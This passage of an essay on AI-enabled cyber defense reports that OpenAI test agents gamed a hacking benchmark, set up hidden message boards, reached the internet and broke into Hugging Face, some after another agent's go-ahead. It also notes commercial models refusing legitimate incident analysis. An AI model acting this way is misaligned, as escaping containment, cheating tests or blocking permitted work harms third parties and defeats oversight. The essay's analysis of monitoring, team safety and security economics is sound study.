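Several obvious fixes did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the agents a group chat, had them review one another's work, and told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap.

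Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. The most reliable remedy was to do this and also have the manager write a document at the start setting out what a safe system had to do. With both measures, teams did about as well as single agents in the sepsis task on every model. In the news task they came within a few points, except on Opus 4.6, where they trailed by 8. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more, so the two measures worked in different ways. An independent ethics lead also helped teams of Opus 4.1 agents that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

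These experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, and none of the teams was defending anything. But defensive agents often divide their work similarly. One monitors a company's email, another its payroll and a third its customer database, and an intruder may pass through all three. If each agent detects one slightly odd event and leaves it for another to investigate, adding a fourth agent won't help. The company would do better to make one of the three responsible for tracking intruders across the systems.

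### Harm from systems that should be on the good side

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they needed. It ran them with reduced safeguards on isolated machines. Most of the harm came from a research model that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks looked for the answers elsewhere.

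OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. In training runs as early as May, agents had found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, and then to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked the system out, and the security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

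Over the next few days the agents divided up the work, shared what they found and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they expected to find solutions to the test. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), which reports on an independent investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." A few even acted to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent recognized that it had no authority to attack a real company and paused, but continued when a different agent posted a go-ahead on the board. The refusals did not end the attack, since an agent that only declines to take part does not defend anyone against it. OpenAI began to investigate only on 19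 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity on its own network.

Anyone counting good and bad AI systems in June 2026 would have counted these agents as good. A large developer had trained them, nobody had told them to attack another company, and the test was meant to make AI safer. Having many of them helped the attack, because each agent could build on what the others had discovered.

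The conditions were unusual. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT can make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. The company also had monitors that it estimated would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running them on these tests. These facts offer some reassurance about ordinary use. But because the same model's behavior can vary a hundredfold with its surroundings, a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere.

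Anthropic searched the records of recent internal tests of its unreleased models for similar behavior, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Among the tests run inside its isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. Models took advantage of various faulty settings but did not compromise anything outside. Anthropic has also built a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

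Even rare incidents like the one at Hugging Face can greatly reduce the ratio of well-behaved agents to harmful ones. Suppose a million well-behaved agents outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one. If one in a hundred of the well-behaved agents starts doing harm, there are 11,000 harmful agents and 990,000 others, a ratio of ninety to one. Copies of the same model are likely to go wrong in the same circumstances, so many agents could become harmful at once.

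### Defenders need permission

Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days. But the commercial models that the company tried first refused to do this analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The company advises defenders to have a suitable model ready before they need one, though it does not oppose safeguards on commercial models. Defenders without such a model may find that similar safeguards make many capable systems unavailable to them during an attack.

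The law also limits what defenders can do on computers that don't belong to them or their clients. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access somebody else's computer without authorization, and has no exception for victims who want to hack back. A company whose AI traces an attack to a stranger's server generally has to ask the owner for permission or call the police.

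Defensive systems that strike back can harm uninvolved people, because attackers often work through machines that belong to somebody else. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents in the July incident launched their main attack from an application that a customer was running on Modal, an unrelated cloud company. If Hugging Face's defensive systems had been free to strike back at the source, they might have disabled the work of somebody who had nothing to do with the attack. If many defenders acted this way, one system could also mistake another's countermeasures for a new attack and strike back.

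Governments can authorize more, but usually slowly and for a narrow purpose. In 2021 attackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install hidden access programs on thousands of servers. More than a month after Microsoft announced the flaws, the FBI got a court's permission to remove those programs from hundreds of American machines without asking the owners first. The FBI did not patch the flaws, and the warrant did not cover servers abroad.

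Courts could issue such orders faster, and owners could agree in advance to let certain defenders act on their machines. Both changes would make it more useful for defenders to outnumber attackers. They would also give more systems the power to interfere with other people's computers, which is harder to recommend after the events of July 2026. For now, defense depends on how many systems are allowed to act on the machines under attack, which may be very few.

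### What diversity and named responsibility restore

People who expect greater numbers to keep us safe can fairly reply that these are problems of organization, which defenders can largely fix. Adding a different model can stop attacks that fool every copy of the first. Suppose 1% of attacks fool every copy of one model, and 1% fool every copy of another. If half of the attacks that fool one also fool the other, using both models cuts the share that always gets through from 1% to 0.5%. Chen found that, at equal quality, a mix of models with less similar errors did better than repeated answers from a single model. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation between the nine judges' errors would make them worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

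The disappointing results for panels are also partly due to majority voting. A defender could instead investigate whenever any one model objects. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 72% of the items, but at least one of the nine models was right on 95%. It is hard to know which model to believe, though, because at least one was wrong on 71% of the items. Investigating every disagreement would take a great deal of work, so a large advantage in computing power or working hours could help.

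Defenders can also add protections that don't depend on a model's judgment. A daily limit on transfers caps a bank's losses even if no model on the market detects the fraud. People are also worth including because their mistakes seem more varied than models' mistakes, although they are slow and expensive.

Making a named team member responsible for safety gets a team to act on problems its members can see. But the safety leads in *Aligning AI Teams* ran on the same model as their teammates, so they presumably had the same blind spots. A lead running on a different model might help with both inaction and shared blind spots. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this, because every team in their experiments used a single model.

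## Who pays for defense and who stays unprotected

Most defensive AI systems will work for whoever pays for them, and a company that buys protection mainly wants to protect itself. Defenders may therefore have far more total computing power than attackers and still neglect weaknesses that mostly endanger others.

How much one party's neglect harms the others depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. If a city has a single wall whose strength depends on all the work put into it, the sum of the builders' efforts counts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest part, only the least effort counts (the weakest-link case). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the greatest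 effort counts (the best-shot case).

Suppose three defenders make efforts of 3, 5 and 8, and then another one joins them.

| What protection depends on | Before the newcomer | Newcomer's effort is 2 | Newcomer's effort is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 16 | 18 | 26 |
| The least effort (weakest link) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The greatest effort (best shot) | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Some defensive work, such as testing software, depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. People who expect a good majority to protect everyone usually have this kind of work in mind. But Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that whether a program is correct can depend on its most careless programmer. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers.

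In a weakest-link problem, the risk of failure grows with the number of members. If 1,000 organizations each have a 99.9% chance of keeping attackers out, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, each would need a 99.999% chance of success. This matters most when one failure gives an attacker everything they need, as when many companies store copies of the same dangerous model, or when a single DNA supplier fills orders without screening them. It matters less for ordinary theft, where each break-in mainly harms one victim.

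### Leaving the work to others

Even when everyone's work adds to a shared defense, people may leave the work to whoever needs it most. For example, a hospital and its software supplier might share a records system. A break-in would cost the hospital $1,000,000 and the supplier $400,000. Without security work, the chance of a break-in is 64%. Each unit of work costs $50,000 and halves that chance.

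| Units of work | Chance of a break-in | Hospital's saving from the last unit | Supplier's saving from the last unit | Combined saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | $320,000 | $128,000 | $448,000 |
| 2 | 16% | $160,000 | $64,000 | $224,000 |
| 3 | 8% | $80,000 | $32,000 | $112,000 |
| 4 | 4% | $40,000 | $16,000 | $56,000 |
| 5 | 2% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |

On its own, the supplier would buy two units and the hospital three. When they share the system, the supplier buys none, because the hospital will bring the total up to three anyway and anything the supplier bought would only save the hospital money. Neither buys a fourth unit, although it would cost $50,000 and save them a combined $56,000. Varian shows that, in general, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs pays for all the defense, the others pay nothing, and the total is too low.

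Adding members doesn't fix this. If ten identical hospitals shared the system, each would still want three units in total, although at least six would be worth buying for the group. A newcomer raises the total only if it has more to lose than the others or can do the work more cheaply. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding backups can make a system less reliable, because people may put in less effort when somebody else will check or repeat their work.

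In weakest-link problems, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member, so everyone may settle for very little. Varian finds that members do better if they act one after another and can see what the others have done. Each then knows that the next will match a higher standard, up to the level that the least motivated member will accept. When security depends on the members' total effort, acting in turn can backfire, because whoever goes first may do nothing and leave the work to the others.

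New protections can also fail to spread because they work only once many people use them. Anderson and Moore point out that SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, spread because an organization benefited from adopting it even if no others did. Developers of AI defenses would do well to offer the same advantage where they can, so that, for example, the first bank to use a system benefits before others join.

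### Who bears the loss

The supplier in the example loses something in a break-in, but often the person who could prevent an attack loses nothing from it. Anderson credits Varian with observing that computer users might happily spend $100 to protect themselves from viruses, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. The same goes for AI agents, since an owner may not even notice that their hijacked agent is attacking strangers.

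Changing who bears the loss can work better than spending more. When American bank customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong or refund them. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those countries became careless and eventually had widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. These are only a few countries, and they differed in other ways too, but the comparison counts against the idea that whoever has more resources will be safer.

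Liability should usually fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. Suppose the software supplier can do a unit of security work for $35,000, while the hospital pays $50,000. The supplier still does nothing because it doesn't have to cover the hospital's losses, so the hospital buys three units for $150,000. If the supplier also had to cover those losses, it would buy four units for $140,000.

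For a weakest-link problem, Varian recommends instead that courts set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay. A hospital that expects full compensation has no reason to guard its own passwords, and nothing the supplier does can make up for that.

Both rules work only if the liable party can be found and can pay. A developer worth $1 billion has little more to fear from a $100 billion claim than from a $1 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. Insurance could help with smaller losses, but Anderson and Moore note that insurers avoid risks that strike many customers at once, and a flaw in a widely used AI model would be such a risk.

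### How much protection is worth buying

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb gave the best-known answer to this question in 2002. In their model, a firm would lose L in a breach, and spending z on security lowers the chance of one from p(0) to p(z). The firm chooses z to maximize

[p(0) − p(z)] × L − z

They assumed that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, that the loss is fixed, and that attackers don't adapt to the firm's defenses. For two broad families of curves p(z), they showed that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss.

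For example, suppose a breach would cost a firm L = $1,000,000 and has probability p(z) = 0.4 / (1 + z/100,000), where z is the firm's security spending in dollars. With no spending, the expected loss is $400,000. The firm does best by spending $100,000, a quarter of that loss, which halves the chance of a breach to 20%. Halving it again would cost another $200,000 but reduce the expected loss by only $100,000, so the firm should accept the remaining risk.

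Later researchers found curves for which the 37% limit does not hold. In one simple case, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 can remove the risk completely by isolating its system for $390,000, and nothing cheaper helps. The firm should pay, even though this is 97.5% of its expected loss. The limit assumes diminishing returns, and this case violates that assumption, as do many real security projects that are useless until they are finished.

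The calculation also counts only the firm's own losses. If the breach would cost other people a further $3,000,000, the best amount to spend for society as a whole is $300,000, three times what the firm will choose. A million firms could therefore each follow the formula correctly and still leave the public badly protected.

### Why many badly defended people escape harm

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet estimates from around 2011 put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this through the attacker's costs and income. A criminal who attacks people in bulk has to earn more from the attacks that succeed than he spends on all of them, including those that fail.

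They use the example of people whose bank password is their dog's name. Suppose 1% of customers do this, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. If these are independent, an attacker gets into one account per million customers. If a hundred attackers try this, they get into the same account and have to share the money. The careless customer is safe because other customers are careful or are careless in different ways.

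When enough people choose good passwords, guessing is no longer worth the effort for attackers, so even people with bad passwords benefit. This is a real case of safety in numbers, and free riding does no harm here. The protection lasts only while attackers can't easily tell who has a bad password.

Attackers have trouble telling profitable victims from unprofitable ones. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides attacks into those that take little extra effort to aim at more people, such as mass emails, and those that take work for each victim. Attackers of the second kind need to pick victims well. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 has to be profitable, the attacker must find signs that are about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest. By comparison, a mammogram flags about 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of those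 without, a ratio of only 14.5.

A thief who breaks into a bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Herley writes that a mule can handle one or two transfers before later ones start to bounce. A thief with a thousand stolen passwords and ten mules therefore has little use for most of the passwords.

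*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper by Herley, concludes that attackers who put work into each victim have to look for unusually valuable ones. Everyone else is protected mainly because attacking them isn't worth a criminal's time.

### When attackers' labor becomes cheap

AI agents could take that protection away. The writer who expects dense searches for software flaws to favor defenders is much less hopeful about break-ins. In 2026, the writer argued that criminals had too few skilled people to attack every profitable target, so they concentrated on the best ones. Malware that carries an AI agent could act like a patient, competent intruder on every machine it reaches and write convincing messages to everyone in the owner's address book. The writer thinks this could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, despite defenses.

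The arithmetic supports at least part of this. Suppose a break-in takes a person five hours at $50 an hour, and one attempt in 20 yields $1,000. The attacker spends $250 per attempt for an average return of $50, so he leaves such targets alone. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $2, the average profit is $48 per attempt.

AI also makes it easier for attackers to choose victims. A human attacker breaks even if one attempt in four succeeds, while an AI agent needs only one in 500. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, the human has to find signs that are 2,500 times as common among profitable victims as in the whole population. The agent can use signs that are only 20 times as common, which is close to what a mammogram achieves in detecting breast cancer.

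AI has less room to improve attacks that are already very cheap. Roitzsch (2010), in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, summarizes an estimate that tailoring a mass attack might raise its yield 4.5 times, but would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost per person. At ten cents per million tokens, that buys 200 tokens from a language model, which is enough to write a short email but not to research the recipient. So AI may change the middle of the market most, where victims have a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to lose.

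Cheap labor also doesn't supply more money mules. If getting the money out is the bottleneck, stealing more passwords mostly lowers their price. Ransomware avoids this problem because victims pay the attacker directly. It works best against people without good backups, who often have little protection of any kind.

The blog post *The Sutton effect* reports on an early study in which Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found that AI-assisted programming had not yet made much difference to the cybercrime business. But they studied criminals who use AI to write code, which is a smaller step than having AI carry out the whole break-in.

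If the argument is right, small businesses and individuals will need defenses they are unlikely to buy. Their banks, email providers and software suppliers are better placed to provide those defenses. A bank that catches fraudulent transfers protects all its customers, including careless ones, and can spread the cost among them.

Defenders can also make attacks unprofitable by adding many decoys. Herley suggests phantom bank accounts that exist only to waste attackers' effort. In the example above, nine phantom accounts for every real one would cut the agent's average takings from $50 to $5, still above its $2 cost. With 99 for every real one, average takings would fall to 50 cents and the attack would lose money. Decoys would barely delay an attacker who needs only one success rather than a profit.

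### Paying to make an attack unprofitable

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when a defender should try to do this. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender pays to search for flaws before attackers find them and to repair the system after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw.

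The defender finds flaws at rate m and repairs a compromised system at rate μ, so a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time the system stays compromised, pays c for each unit of effort, and finds flaws at rate r per unit of effort. With effort a, the attacker wins the race with chance ra / (ra + m), and expects to gain

(v / μ) × ra / (ra + m) − c × a

The best choice for the attacker is to make no effort at all if

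m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Better searching can therefore make up for slower repair, and vice versa. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, v = 4 and every other quantity is 1, so the attacker has a 50% chance of getting in. The defender can deter the attack by doubling both rates or by quadrupling one. If attacks became ten times cheaper, the defender would need to raise both rates by a further factor of about 3.2.

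Deterrence can cost the defender more than it saves. The table applies Majumdar and Chavan's formulas to one of their examples, in which the defender loses 8 per unit of time. The search and repair rates both start at 1. Raising the search rate by one costs 0.6, and raising the repair rate by one costs 1.2.

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Best search rate | Best repair rate | Chance of a compromise | Average time compromised |
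|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 73% | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |

When attacks are expensive, the defender doesn't need to buy anything. When an attack costs 0.6, full deterrence is worth paying for. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to accept that most of them will succeed and spend all the extra money on faster repair, even though repair costs twice as much per unit as searching. If an attack costs 0.25, a defender who could improve only the search would suffer just as many compromises, but they would last more than twice as long.

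These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real attacks. Still, judging by them, a sensible response to cheap AI attackers is to spend more on detecting and ending break-ins. This advice depends on the attacker gaining steadily for as long as access lasts, as someone renting out hijacked computers does. A thief who copies a secret file in the first minute loses nothing when the defender repairs the system an hour later.

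The model also has only one defender, whereas a real attacker who finds one company too hard to attack may turn to another. Criminals who run networks of hijacked computers have tended to gather at the internet providers that police their customers least, and to move when a provider cracks down. Some of the break-ins a company pays to prevent may therefore happen to other companies instead.

### Attackers who do not want money

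All these attackers stop when an attack costs more than it earns. Herley excludes people with other motives from the analysis, and notes that the profit constraint disappears if the gain is unlimited or the cost is zero. Someone who wants to destroy a system also doesn't need money mules, and succeeds as soon as the damage is done.

Under Majumdar and Chavan's condition, if such a person values success a hundred times as much as a thief would, the defender has to search and repair ten times as fast to deter them. Varian reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. The attacker gives up if the defender has more at stake relative to costs, but if the attacker has more at stake, the defender has to work at full capacity indefinitely.

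Raising the cost of an attack still helps against determined attackers, because it limits how often they can try. A group with $10,000 can make a hundred attempts at $100 each. If each has a 1% chance of success, the group has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At $1,000 an attempt, it can afford only ten, and its chance falls to just under 10%.

A rogue AI would probably fall somewhere between a thief and a fanatic. While it still needs money and computing power, it has to gain more from a break-in than it uses up, so defenses that make ordinary crime unprofitable would slow its growth. But if it runs on stolen hardware, it spends much less on each attempt than a paying customer would. Once it has enough resources for its planned attack, it no longer needs to make a profit.

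Such an attacker may also choose targets that thieves would ignore. It is hard to make money by hacking the controls of a small town's water supply, so the utility may have seen few serious attacks. Most of the harm from a poisoned supply would fall on the residents, and a utility that weighed only its own expected losses would have little reason to pay for better protection.

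## From a found flaw to a repaired system

When a defender finds a flaw before any attacker does, each copy of the program stays vulnerable until somebody writes a patch and the machine's owner installs it. People other than the finder do most of that work.

| Step | What has to happen | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody notices a possible flaw | Anyone searching the code, increasingly with an AI model |
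| Confirmation | Somebody reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is | A security researcher |
| Disclosure | The finder reports the flaw privately | The finder, and a developer with time to read the report |
| Patch writing | Somebody removes the flaw without breaking anything else | Developers who know the code (in open-source projects, the maintainers) |
| Release | A new version goes out | The developers, then every company that builds the program into its own products |
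| Installation | The new version replaces the old one | The owner of each machine |

The process can go no faster than its slowest step. If AI systems confirm 500 flaws a week and draft 200 patches, but the maintainers have time to review only 20, 20 flaws a week get fixed. Having many more good AI systems than malicious ones therefore helps only as far as it speeds up the slowest step, and so far AI has sped up discovery much more than any later step.

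Disclosure has a deadline because developers might otherwise ignore a report for years. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 45 days give users time to install the patch before the details appear.

### What a patch gives away

A patch can alert attackers to the flaw, as Rescorla worried, even without those details. Attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one, see which lines the developers changed, and work out what was wrong. In an open-source project, the change may be visible to everyone before most users have the new version.

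The attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which used to take rare skill. Nidhi Aggarwal and Sandeep Singh of HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report flaws, write in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws.

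Attackers have already used AI in this way. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits. The attacker needed less than four hours to run their own code on a real victim's machine, and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

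Suppose that an owner takes T days to install a patch, and that attackers used to need E days to build an exploit but now work m times as fast. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, gives the time for which the owner is exposed as

max(0, T − E / m)

If an owner takes 30 days to repair a flaw and attackers need 20 days to exploit it, the system is exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attackers ten times as fast, they need only 2 days, and the system is exposed for 28. If the owner also becomes ten times as fast, the exposure falls to one day.

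So AI could make this race safer if it sped up both sides equally, but installing fixes is hard to speed up. A hospital has to check that a new version still works with its other equipment. Many routers and industrial controllers rarely get updates, and some can't receive them at all. For this reason, the writer who expects AI to favor defenders in the long run expects a rough 2026 and 2027. The writer notes that organizations commonly have tens of thousands of known, unfixed flaws on their machines and take several weeks on average to fix one.

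Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but two months later enough computers were still unpatched for the worm to disrupt hospitals across England.

### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

A developer has to write a patch before anyone can install it. If a team receives *a* confirmed flaws per week and can fix *μ*, its backlog grows by *a* − *μ* per week whenever *a* is larger. A team that receives 40 per week and can fix 10 will have 1,560 unfixed flaws after a year. If twice as many searchers then send it 80 per week, its backlog will grow by 70 per week instead of 30.

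Waiting times become long even before that point. If reports arrive at random and some repairs take much longer than others, a standard result for queues puts the average time from report to patch at

1 / (μ − a)

If a team can fix 10 flaws a week, the average time from a flaw's arrival to its repair is half a week when 8 arrive each week, one week when 9 arrive, and ten weeks when 9.9 arrive. A small increase in arrivals may therefore cause long delays for a team that is already almost fully occupied.

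Optimists can reply that old software contains a limited number of flaws, so the flood of reports must end. Faghani's model supports this. It separates the surge in discoveries of flaws that built up over years from the steady supply of new ones that developers add. In the long run, searchers can't keep finding flaws faster than developers create them, and the backlog is stable if developers fix flaws faster than new actionable ones are found.

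But the shock can last a long time. Suppose a program contains 2,000 old flaws, and its developers add 5 new ones a week and can fix 10. If an AI system finds all the old flaws at once, the developers can fix only 5 of them a week while keeping up with the new ones, so they will need 400 weeks, nearly eight years. If they could fix 50 flaws a week, they would need less than one year, but a better search tool can't shorten the work in either case.

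A flaw in a backlog is no more dangerous than it was before anyone found it, as long as the report stays private. The danger is that attackers running similar models will find the same flaw, or that the disclosure deadline will pass before the patch is ready. Overloaded teams also get worse at choosing what to fix first. Faghani models this by dividing the quality of their choices by 1 + s × (L − 1), where L is the number of reports divided by the number the team can sort, and s is the team's sensitivity to overload. At s = 1, a team with three times as many reports as it can sort chooses a third as well.

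Faghani also models what happens after a break-in, when an intruder moves from one machine to others that trust it. In a simple case, each machine gives access to ten others, and an intruder takes over each at a rate of 5% a day, so one compromised machine leads to half a new one per day. If defenders clean up a machine after one day on average, the intrusion dies out. If they take four days, each compromised machine leads to two more and the intrusion grows. A larger backlog raises the 5% because more neighboring machines have usable flaws. Segmentation (restricting the connections between machines) lowers it.

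Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems to compare the remedies. When flaws turned up eight times as fast as before in a network where a few systems have most of the connections, doubling the repair capacity left 66% of the systems compromised, weighted by importance. Weakening the connections by 60% left 83% compromised, and doing both left 62%. Faster repair therefore worked better than segmentation at these strengths, although the paper's summary suggests that segmentation can work better in such networks. The networks were invented, so the percentages are not estimates for any real company.

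Cosandal and colleagues add attackers who attract more attackers, as happens when criminals share an exploit. For each active attacker, new ones arrive at rate λ, and each uses the flaw and leaves at rate θ, so their number grows at rate λ − θ. Defenders find flaws at rate δ. They can patch μ flaws per unit of time while γ new ones appear, which leaves a spare capacity of μ − γ. The expected number of attacks on each flaw is finite only if

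λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

Defenders have to outpace the attackers' growth in both discovery and repair, so excelling at one can't make up for failing at the other. If a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of repair, defenders do best when δ = μ − γ.

In the paper's main example, AI doubles the abilities of both sides, and the defenders lose.

| | Before | After both sides double |
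|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Rate at which defenders find flaws | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected attacks on each flaw | 34 | No limit |

"No limit" means that rare flaws that stay open for a very long time collect so many attacks that the average has no finite value. This result depends on doubling only some of the rates. In this example, AI attracts attackers twice as fast, but they don't finish and leave any faster, and developers don't add flaws any faster. If those rates doubled too, everything would happen in half the time and the average would stay at 34. The average also stays finite in a second version of the model, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw. The example therefore shows that equal progress can hurt defenders, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

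### Project Glasswing

The largest public test of AI-assisted repair began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. About 50 partners, all responsible for widely used software, searched their own code and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

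Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. To spare maintainers false alarms, six outside security firms reproduced some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. But by 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports without this check, because some maintainers had asked for that. By then, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity.

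Maintainers couldn't keep up, although Anthropic had reported only about 7% of the possible flaws it had found. Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The table compares the May figures, some of which Openwall (2026) recorded at the time, with those on Anthropic's dashboard as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

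| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws still without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Over those months Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. The true position is probably somewhat better, because some projects may have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing and new reports take time to act on. But a flaw counts as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, even if no one has installed it.

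Confirmation was also backlogged. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, and had confirmed 6,009 of those they reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people who can check the findings. The service it announced, OSS Scanner, sends projects unchecked reports if they ask for them, so maintainers get the reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves.

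### What the critics got right

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is much less impressed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger gained 15 fixes between early September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. VulnCheck also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total.

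Some of this criticism rests on a misreading. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time of VulnCheck's September review and 629 in November, an increase of 208 rather than 15. The ledger probably lags behind because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the about 1,650 duplicates show that the early totals were too high. VulnCheck misread them as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic waited.

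Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also concludes that only part of the criticism holds up, and notes that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly patches it, outsiders can't count it. This may make the project look less successful than it was, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the most impressive claims. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained about this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data", and noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

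Other criticisms are harder to answer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is marked urgent, the label doesn't help an overloaded team decide what to fix first. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

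The unchecked reports have done worse in at least one project, curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By November, its maintainers had judged 25 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, according to VulnCheck. They accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected nineteen. This is only one project, but it suggests that human review was useful and that skipping it moves the bottleneck to maintainers, who have even less time.

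### What early access bought

Glasswing gave its partners time to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla used that time to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Attackers who get a similar model later will not find those flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

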